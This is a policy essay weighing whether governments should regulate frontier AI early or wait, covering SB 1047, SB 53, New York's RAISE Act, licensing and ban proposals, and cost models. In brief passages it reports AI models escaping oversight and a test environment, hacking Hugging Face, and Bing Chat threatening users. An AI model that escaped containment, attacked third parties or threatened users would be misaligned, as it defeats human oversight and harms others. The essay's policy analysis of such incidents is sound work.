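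Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Independent audits would have started in 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If a violation caused harm or created an imminent threat, the state could seek up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% after that. For a model just over the cost threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

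Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a system was used and would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. Both objections, that the bill covered too little and that it covered too much, rest on the view that size is a poor stand-in for risk.

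Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and said that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. His veto therefore supports the view that this mandate was badly aimed more than the view that every mandate should wait. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, replied in a press release from California Senate District 11 that the veto was a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats may materialise quickly.

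### Did DeepSeek make the $100 million line obsolete?

Within three months of Newsom's veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, a model it said cost just under $5.6 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, an open model that competed with the leading American ones. The vetoed bill's $100 million threshold already seemed obsolete.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. heise online's *DeepSeek* reports that the company said this left out earlier research and experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complained in *DeepSeek* that people were equating the cost of one V3 run with the whole cost of creating R1. Comparing $5.6 million with an American company's total budget is the same mistake.

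The correction about costs is right, but SB 1047 did not count total development costs either. It counted the computing power used in training, at cloud prices, which is close to what DeepSeek reported. By that measure, V3 cost about one-eighteenth of the bill's threshold, too little to be covered. It also fell short of the bill's computing threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion parameters active for each one. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. A regulator could have argued that failed runs and computer-generated training data ought to count, which Ball and Ramakrishnan list as open questions, but would have needed to find thirty times as much computing to reach the threshold.

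Calling the threshold obsolete is too strong. It would still have covered the leading developers, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems in mid-2025 at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It would have missed capable followers, including those that publish their weights, but nobody showed that V3 could cause a critical harm.

Falling prices are better evidence against the dollar line than DeepSeek is. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. By early 2025 Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 with just under that many operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. A model was covered only if it crossed both lines, so ever larger models would have escaped as computing got cheaper. From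 2027 a state agency could have updated the operations line every year, but the dollar line could move only with inflation. Only the legislature could have fixed this, so by Collingridge's test the error had a high control cost.

OpenAI's o1 models, released the same month as the veto, exposed a different weakness in the bill. They improve by using more computing power when they answer, and the small version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

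Bargaining caused part of SB 1047's poor targeting. An earlier draft also covered any model likely to match what 10²⁶ operations would have produced in 2024, however little it cost to train. Legislators removed that clause and added the $100 million condition. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, said this change severely weakened the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain the condition as a response to critics who feared that the bill would cover ordinary models as computing got cheaper. More years of research would not have prevented that compromise, and a bill written later has to go through the same kind of bargaining.

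### What a premature mandate is supposed to cost

The best documented of the alleged harms of early regulation is that rules aim at the wrong target. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) reports that the EU's first draft of its AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages without using the words "large language model" or "generative". Policymakers at the time worried mostly about discrimination and surveillance. Leicht's *A Moving Target* describes how the EU added rules for general-purpose models late in the process, with thresholds based on training compute, and how developers then turned to methods that made those thresholds unreliable. These cases show early drafts missing their target, but they are weaker evidence of the resulting damage, because the EU changed its draft before adopting it and SB 1047 never took effect.

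One argument for waiting is that compliance costs favour incumbents, since a $2 million programme takes 0.2% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $10 million one. Levine says that Europe's data protection law burdened startups in this way while big firms absorbed the expense. There is less evidence for AI. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* reports an official estimate that California's rules on assessing the risks of processing personal data would cost all businesses a total of $89 million to $354 million in the first year, and 15% to 30% of the first-year average in each later year. If that pattern is typical, firms spend much of the money at the start and would recover little of it if the rules were repealed a year later, which strengthens the option-value argument for waiting. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* estimates that a different bill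 would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years, but that estimate comes from asking four language models, and their answers varied widely.

None of these figures concerns a mandate on frontier AI. SB 1047 exempted any developer that spent less than $100 million on training compute (or $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model), so it would have placed no direct duties on most startups. The stronger objection is that the bill could have hurt startups indirectly, because many small companies build on open models and a large developer that feared liability might have stopped publishing them. That is plausible, but nobody could measure the effect because the bill never became law.

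Lost experimentation is the hardest harm of early regulation to prove, because the evidence is work that was never done. Bryan and Teodoridis give nuclear power as an example. In the 1950s, engineers were researching dozens of reactor types. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light water reactors took over the world market, though experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency or safety. Collingridge thought nuclear power had become too rigid to correct, and on Bryan and Teodoridis's account, regulators helped make it so. Regulators were not the only cause, since the government also subsidised reactor development and liability insurance.

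Bryan and Teodoridis worry that a limit on AI model size could block research that makes models safer, because there is some evidence that more complex models are easier to align and interpret. They propose something narrower than a general delay: keeping advance restrictions for specific, foreseeable and preventable harms, and relying more on liability elsewhere.

Levine's evidence on this point is much weaker. He notes that the seven largest American technology firms are worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and names European regulation as a key cause. But Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon were already very large before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and the two economies differ in many other ways, including their capital markets.

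### Whether the option survives the wait

The main reply to these arguments is that they hold only if the government can still act later, as the calculation assumed. Some supporters of waiting would deliberately give up that ability. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) asked Congress to pause AI regulation while everyone learns more, and his checklist for Congress that month included a national framework or moratorium to hold back state bills. Such a pause takes away a state's right to act on what it learns. Leicht thinks nobody yet knows enough to write comprehensive rules, but he opposed a federal moratorium on state laws because AI could require urgent action at any point. The Senate struck that moratorium from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

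Congress would have kept its power to legislate under a moratorium, and both Rinehart and Ball think catastrophic risk is a federal matter. But then only Congress has the option to regulate later, and the residents of a state that stands aside benefit from the delay only if Congress eventually acts.

California did keep its option to regulate after the veto. The state enacted SB 53 a year later, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois as having frontier laws too. All three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so legislators who waited passed something milder than the mandate Newsom had vetoed. Amendments to meet opponents' concerns had also removed from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust whom the law covered, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.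 The revenue threshold for a large developer had risen from $100 million to $500 million. The test based on company size looks like something legislators had learned, as it resembles what Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. The loss of the audits looks more like bargaining, because it is hard to name anything people discovered in that year that made audits less useful.

Delay also benefits developers, who could release new models without passing any state test while California waited. Levine warns that incumbents capture regulators and turn rules against smaller rivals. That danger is real, but a company with enough influence to shape a rule in its favor can also use that influence to postpone one.

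Some supporters of waiting want governments to prepare. Thierer's checklist includes resources and training for agencies that face new AI problems, and Levine wants officials to gather information before they write rules. Neither proposal would give an agency the power to stop a release. A government that adopted both would know more when the evidence arrived, but it would still have to win a vote over the opposition of companies that had grown in the meantime.

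## The case for acting early

Supporters of early mandates doubt that a government that waits will still be able to act once it knows more. Some harms are permanent, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after copies have spread or undo the deaths from an engineered disease. Proof of the danger may come only when the harm occurs, too late to prevent it. Meanwhile, the companies that would fight a mandate grow richer and gain customers who depend on them.

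In the two-period example, the government was justified in acting early if the harm was certain to be permanent or if the legislature was certain not to pass the mandate later, as long as the government could very probably repeal an unneeded mandate.

The claim about permanence is hard to dispute for open-weight models and mass deaths, but the claim about evidence is less secure. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders about a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight and even committed cybercrimes. If warnings like these come before a catastrophe, legislators can act on them. ARI (2026) partly answers this point by complaining that companies have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, since legislators can act on a near miss only if they hear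 about it.

The evidence for the political claim is also mixed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. That suggests the industry is strong, but not necessarily that it is getting stronger. Public concern has also grown. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more oversight than President Trump wants.

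### How a demand for evidence can mislead

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues against evidence standards so high that governments neglect whole classes of risk. The evidence that reaches officials is a biased sample because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, for example, the company patched it but never published a report on the causes.

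Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model to stop insulting an ethnic group, but subtler biases in its word associations persist. Unprecedented accidents have no earlier cases to learn from. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before its tenth launch destroyed it. The companies that face regulation also do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

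Casper and colleagues add a historical argument, drawing on Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, industries promoted biased science and then said there was not enough evidence to act. To show how familiar this argument sounds, Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the subject blacked out and ask readers to guess the source. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that the science of global warming was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

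The resemblance shows that people can misuse a call for evidence, but it doesn't show that the call is wrong about AI. A book about industries that hid real dangers leaves out false alarms, and the people who correctly doubted those must have used much the same words. Tobacco is also an odd precedent for acting before harm is clear. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the doctor who testified a year later was resisting existing evidence. The case is a good reason to distrust an interested party's view of how much proof is enough.

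Casper and colleagues' remedy is to make the production of evidence the first aim of regulation. They list 15 goals:

- Governments would set up AI institutes to study risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers would register frontier models with the government, including models they do not plan to release.
- Developers would document each model's intended behaviour and scale, its risks, their plans to reduce them, their security, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting the model down. They would also monitor models in use and report serious incidents.
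- Independent assessors would examine the models, and the public would get redacted copies of the documents.
- Courts could compare a developer's paperwork with that of its peers.
- The law would protect whistleblowers and require labels on AI-generated content.

These duties would give companies more reason to look for hazards and record them. Lawyers commonly warn engineers against putting a hazard in writing, because a plaintiff may later find the email. If the law requires a written risk assessment, and a court can compare it with a competitor's, a sparse assessment also creates legal risk. Casper and colleagues counted that, in February 2025, the EU fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five, while the United States fully met only one, which was having an institute. State laws such as California's SB 53 have since required some of the missing documents.

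Most of these goals are duties to disclose, so they are not mandates in the sense used here. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about process from substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and they concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They make a strong case for early reporting laws, but stopping a release before harm occurs requires a further argument.

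### When delay multiplies the damage

One argument for acting early comes from *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), which treats AI as part of a complex system whose many interacting parts can turn a small fault into a large one. A power cut can bring down the internet, which can cause more power cuts. Similarly, a flaw in one general-purpose model can reach every product built on it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue that when a risk spreads like this, the harm from delay is often multiplicative, while the burden of early safeguards is often additive.

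Suppose a harm has an expected cost of 1 in the first period, and that cost doubles each period after that. A safeguard stops the harm completely but costs 10 a period, and nobody learns anything new in the meantime.

| Periods of delay | Harm suffered | Safeguard costs saved | Net cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | −17 |
| 4 | 15 | 40 | −25 |
| 6 | 63 | 60 | 3 |
| 8 | 255 | 80 | 175 |
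| 10 | 1,023 | 100 | 923 |

Even though the harm doubles each period, the best policy here is to wait four periods, because the harm doesn't exceed the cost of the safeguard until the fifth, when it reaches 16. But a government that acts four periods too late loses 200 compared with the best policy, while one that acts four periods too early loses only 25. Officials who don't know how far the process has already gone should therefore lean towards acting early.

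The table also assumes that the safeguard works equally well whenever it starts. Kolt and colleagues think this is often false, and compare AI with a pandemic. Closing a border can keep a disease out, but it does much less once the disease is everywhere. So the case for strong intervention can weaken over time even as the evidence of danger improves.

The argument fails if the harm does not spread. A fault in an AI system that has little contact with other systems may do the same damage each period, and if that damage is 1, a safeguard costing 10 is never justified. The argument also fails if the harm stops growing early. If it doubles until it reaches 8 a period and then stays there, the safeguard is still never justified.

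The argument can also fail, less obviously, if the cost of the safeguard multiplies too. If a rule holds back an industry whose benefits also double each period, its cost might run 10, 20, 40 while the harm runs 1, 2, 4, and the harm never catches up. Kolt and colleagues give a modest example of an early safeguard, in which a regulator requires extra guardrails after interim results from red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. The cost of those guardrails is probably additive, but the cost of halting development may not be. The complexity argument therefore supports inexpensive early safeguards better than it supports a halt. It also rests on analogies, because Kolt and colleagues do not measure how fast any AI harm spreads, and they leave setting thresholds for particular cases to later work.

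### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a general legal rule for acting on incomplete evidence, but its versions differ greatly in strength. Under the weak version, a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and limits it to cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this version sensible. The weak version rules out one bad reason for delay, but a legislature must still decide which measure to adopt and when.

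The strong form of the precautionary principle, which Levine attacked, bans anything not yet shown to be safe. Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, objects that there are risks on every side. A regulator who must avoid every unproven danger cannot allow a new medicine, because it may have side effects, and cannot prohibit it either, because patients may die without it.

Sunstein would replace the strong form of the precautionary principle with two narrower principles. Under the one for irreversible harm, set out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), regulators who do not know how large or likely such a harm is should pay for an option to prevent it later. Elsewhere Sunstein sums up this attitude as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". Option value is then a reason to act early. For example, a law requiring developers to secure their models against theft would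 preserve the government's power to restrict those models later, which it loses once a thief has copied them. Such a law costs far less than a ban and would keep most choices open.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) calls for precautions against the worst case when harm could be catastrophic, and gives three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss. Second, politicians delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later. Third, risk, where the odds are known, differs from uncertainty, where they are not.

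The point about politicians weakens Ball's comparison with the pandemic, when people were already dying and the benefits of acting were immediate. A mandate against a future model would require sacrifices before anyone could see what they prevent. The point about uncertainty matters because a government that cannot tell a 1% danger from a 3% one has some reason to give extra weight to the worst outcome. How much extra weight is a matter of judgement, and opponents can also point to worst cases, such as a hostile country building the most powerful systems first.

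### Proposals for licences and halts

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) applied something like the strong form to the riskiest models. A developer would have to present a "safety case", an argument to a regulator that its system poses no unacceptable risk, much as makers of aircraft and drugs do. A government body would license the release of frontier models, and possibly their development. Anderljung and Korinek placed the burden of proof on companies because companies have far more technical expertise than regulators.

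They also stressed that a model's abilities can stay hidden. Researchers had wide access to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for nine months before they discovered how much it helped to ask the model to think step by step. At the time, if the US Commerce Department had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, it was unclear whether any official could have stopped the release.

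Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes a Trump administration framework, which was unpublished as of October, as a de facto licensing system. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the government already has a standing veto over which models reach the market. It proposes mandatory vetting before release, independent oversight of the government's decisions, and safety evaluations that are as open as practicable.

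Other proposals from 2026 would put inspectors inside the companies or create binding standards:

- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for official hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs, and for federal examiners embedded at the leading developers.
- ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have the federal government set binding safety standards and send its own examiners to check compliance. Accredited private verifiers would assist only once there was a market for them that could resist capture by the industry.
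- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would license the verifiers instead of the developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the model to the government, which could then consider an emergency order.

Supporters of these plans say that companies' own rules are not enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions.

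The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, goes much further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a model and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which signed the September letter asking for binding standards,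 praised the sponsors but said a "more measured approach" was necessary.

A pause and a ban need different defences. The pause ends when the department has working rules, so Sunstein's option argument could support it if the rules came quickly. The ban is permanent whatever anyone learns, so its supporters have to argue that superintelligence would be too dangerous under any rules a government could write, or that a later Congress would lift the ban if rules could make it safe enough.

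### What precaution gives up

Precaution can harm people too. Sunstein notes that delaying an oil project by five years is also an irreversible loss, because nobody can use that oil during the delay. If a pause on AI delays a cure by three years, the people who die in those years lose as much as the victims of an accident. Casar evidently takes this concern seriously, since he stressed that his bill would not pause all AI and said he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

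Supporters of early action usually argue that a delay would lose a few years of benefits, while a catastrophe could eliminate all of them. Suppose that advanced AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century. A three-year pause would give up 3% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of losing everything by more than 3 percentage points. In a formal model, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman also find that the possibility of irreversible damage can favour slower adoption.

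The result depends on how much weight future benefits get. If the benefits continue forever but each year's benefits count 4% less than the previous year's, the first three years make up about 11% of the total, and the pause must remove a risk of that size to break even. Both figures leave out the deaths from a catastrophe, which would strengthen the case for pausing. Removing the risk is difficult, however, and if companies resume after three years with no better safeguards, the pause has only postponed the danger along with the benefits. Licensing sacrifices less of the benefit, because models that pass can still reach the public, perhaps some months late.

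### Rivals abroad

Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. A national mandate restrains only the developers it can reach, so if half the danger comes from foreign developers, it prevents half as much harm at the same cost. In the example of a harm of 1,000 and a mandate costing 30, this raises the break-even probability from 3% to 6%. The probability rises further if the mandate drives more development overseas.

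The objection is weaker against a licence to release than against a halt to development. A country can require a licence from every company that sells there, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by moving its laboratory abroad. But the requirement would not cover open-weight models that people download from other countries, or systems that a foreign army keeps for itself. The objection is also weaker if the fear is that developers will lose control of their own systems, because being the first to build such a system offers little protection.

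Supporters of a halt mainly answer the objection that other countries would continue by proposing a treaty. Sanders points to Ronald Reagan's nuclear weapons negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev, and his bill would make international agreements against superintelligence official US policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, prohibit dangerous research and leave today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the two sides do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Until it does, anyone who supports a national halt has to show that it would be worthwhile even if other countries carried on.

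### Rules that miss their target

An early rule can also be so poorly targeted that it discredits later ones. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks what a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would prohibit. It is unclear, for example, whether the pause would cover a coding agent that helps improve a training pipeline. The Sanders-Casar bill has a similar problem, because its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which, read literally, could cover models already on sale.

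A different weakness of licensing is that it needs tests that work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that the most important requirements in one proposed federal framework, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A licensing office with poor tests could block harmless models and approve a dangerous one, and legislators might then hesitate to give it more power.

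A weak law can do similar damage. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated could prevent stronger regulation later. Supporters of early action often say that the opportunity to legislate is closing, which is a reason to accept an imperfect bill. But if Congress is unlikely to return to the subject, the bill's flaws are likely to last.

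Advocates of early regulation can best answer the concern that a mandate will be hard to change or repeal by making the rule easy to correct. Third Way wants any decision to block or release a model to have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Anderljung and Korinek expected standards to change substantially as knowledge grew, with lighter burdens if AI proved less risky than feared. Such provisions lower the chance of a lasting mistake, though reversing a ruling on one model is easier than closing a federal department.

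California passed SB 53 only a year after the veto of SB 1047, which is some evidence that a poorly aimed bill need not ruin the chances of later ones. But SB 1047 never took effect, so voters and companies never saw it fail in practice. The superintelligence ban would be harder to fix than a licensing rule that an agency can amend, because correcting a definition that covered the wrong systems would probably take another act of Congress.

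## The case for building capacity first and binding later

A government gains from waiting only if it learns something in the meantime and can act on it afterwards. Proponents of a third view on timing doubt that governments today can do either, and think governments should develop both abilities before deciding on any mandate. Winter and Bullock (2026), of the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, make this case at length in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on becoming able to regulate well later.

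They start from four assumptions:

- Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
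- Institutions able to provide that oversight take years to build, so the work cannot wait until the systems exist.

Winter and Bullock leave the first assumption for others to defend. The fourth assumption matters most for timing. Ball cited the pandemic as proof that a government can act within weeks. A government can issue emergency orders that fast, but it needs much longer to hire scarce experts and set up secure ways to test models. Public health agencies also existed long before the pandemic.

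### Why Winter and Bullock reject both alternatives

Winter and Bullock argue against leaving AI to the market by comparing it with nuclear technology. They sympathize somewhat with the complaint that governments overregulated nuclear power, but point out that nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons. Anyone who expects AI to need no new rules is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that it will never become as powerful as those weapons. They also warn companies that an unprepared government may regulate harshly and badly once it is alarmed.

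They object to the strong precautionary principle on the familiar ground that a rule can do more harm than the risk it addresses. They take the argument from catastrophe more seriously and call it theoretically sound. But they doubt that restricting AI in democracies would lower the risk of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would keep developing it, and they note that AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. With no way to settle the matter, they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. This is weak support for a technology they compare to the agricultural revolution, because so few precedents are that large.

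They also reject the idea that regulators can predict the dangers and legislate in advance. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer almost immediately made mostly obsolete.

The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock think governments should devote almost unlimited money, effort and political capital to preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of some good effect on so large a transition would still justify its cost a thousand times over. For that to be true, the good effect would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost, or $20 trillion for a $1 billion programme. A transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might involve such sums, but "some" improvement in how it goes might be worth far less. Political capital is also limited in a way that money is not,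 since a legislator who uses it on hiring rules has less left for a mandate.

### What each measure keeps open

Most of the measures would give governments information, which keeps open the option of a narrow, well-aimed mandate instead of a crude one. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency duties, under which companies publish information, from reporting duties, under which they send it to an agency. Publication lets academics and campaigners check the information, but confidential reports can contain more detail because they don't expose trade secrets. Once both duties are working, Winter and Bullock would add audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

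Whistleblower protection lets employees report what companies leave out. Many existing laws protect employees who report crimes, but a dangerous release may be legal. Winter and Bullock cite Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company that released a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law. Winter and Bullock support a bipartisan Senate bill that would protect employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers even if no law was broken.

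Government evaluations preserve the option to act on a particular model and give officials practice before an emergency. Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, into law and fund it properly. Its British counterpart gets roughly ten times as much money.

Other measures protect the government's ability to regulate later. If a foreign government steals a model's weights, no domestic rule can restrict that copy. Winter and Bullock therefore propose detailed security standards that companies would adopt voluntarily but would have to meet to get federal contracts. Hiring determines how quickly an agency can respond, so they also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call up in a crisis.

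Finally, they would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition as the technology changes. Their example of a definition that can become outdated is SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold, though DeepSeek's cheap model is weaker evidence against that threshold than they suggest. They acknowledge that this approach would reduce democratic accountability, because voters have less control over agencies than over legislatures. The Supreme Court has also limited how much rulemaking power Congress can give agencies.

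### Disclosure laws in California and New York

AEI reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws of this kind. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place most duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

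Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors and protects its weights. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains nearly the same duties, but differs on several points:

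| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe it occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, renewed at least every two years |
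| Who pays for oversight | The state | Large developers, in shares |
| Who can add reporting duties | The legislature | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Neither law lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous. New York forbids large developers from operating a frontier model without a current registration, but the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

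Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it generates evidence for later policies. They want California to go further and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The law had already failed to do this in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

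The reason is probably how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm: a death or injury after someone gains access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injures nobody can easily fall outside all four. This is a serious fault in a law meant to supply early evidence, because near misses are the evidence a government most needs.

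New York copied the four categories, but its new office can require more reporting without a vote. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the law's definitions of "frontier developer" and "frontier model". It does not have to review the definition of an incident, and only the legislature can adopt its recommendations.

### How much disclosure is worth

The two-period example can show when a disclosure duty pays for itself. So far it has assumed that a government which waits always learns the truth. Let q now stand for the probability that it does. If it learns nothing, it leaves AI unregulated in the second period too. If harm is reversible and the legislature always acts on proof, waiting costs

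40 − 14q

At q = 0.5 the cost is 33. If a disclosure duty costs 2 and raises q to 0.9, the total falls to 2 + 27.4 = 29.4, a net saving of 3.6.

Disclosure would save the same 3.6 for a government that had imposed a repealable mandate in the first period, because that government too would make a better decision in the second. Disclosure is therefore worth having whether or not governments should delay mandates, and its success would not by itself show that they should.

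But information has no value if the government cannot use it. Let r be the chance that the legislature acts on proof, and let η again be the chance that the harm lasts whatever anyone does. Before its own cost, the duty then saves 5.6 × r × (1 − η):

| Chance that the legislature acts (r) | Harm always reversible (η = 0) | η = 0.25 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.75 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
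| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The duty costs 2, so it is a waste if the legislature has only a one-in-four chance of acting, or if both probabilities are one half.

The example also limits how much a government should spend on preparation. Waiting costs at least 26 however well a government prepares, so a government that starts from 33 should pay no more than 7 to prepare. If one unit is $1 billion, that is $7 billion, which would pay for a very large testing institute but is not "almost unlimited". Winter and Bullock need much higher stakes to reach their conclusion, and they say the size of the stakes is one of the things nobody knows.

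### If-then rules

An if-then rule is a requirement written in advance that takes effect only when someone observes a stated trigger. For example, a law might bar developers from releasing a model without specified safeguards if it gives untrained people expert help in making a pathogen. Winter and Bullock briefly mention such rules as one way to keep regulation flexible.

If-then rules have the advantage that the legislature votes on them before the crisis. If it has only an even chance of acting on proof, the total loss from waiting is 36.5 without the disclosure duty and 35.7 with it, so better information alone helps very little. The total would fall to 29.4 if an if-then rule took effect automatically whenever the truth became known.

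A rule like this only works if someone sets the trigger well, measures it accurately and acts when it is reached. SB 53 illustrates the difficulty because it already resembles an if-then rule that the company writes for itself. A large developer must write a framework that defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic and describes the safeguards it will apply. The state can fine the developer for not following this framework, but the developer can choose high thresholds. It can also loosen the framework as a model approaches a threshold, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

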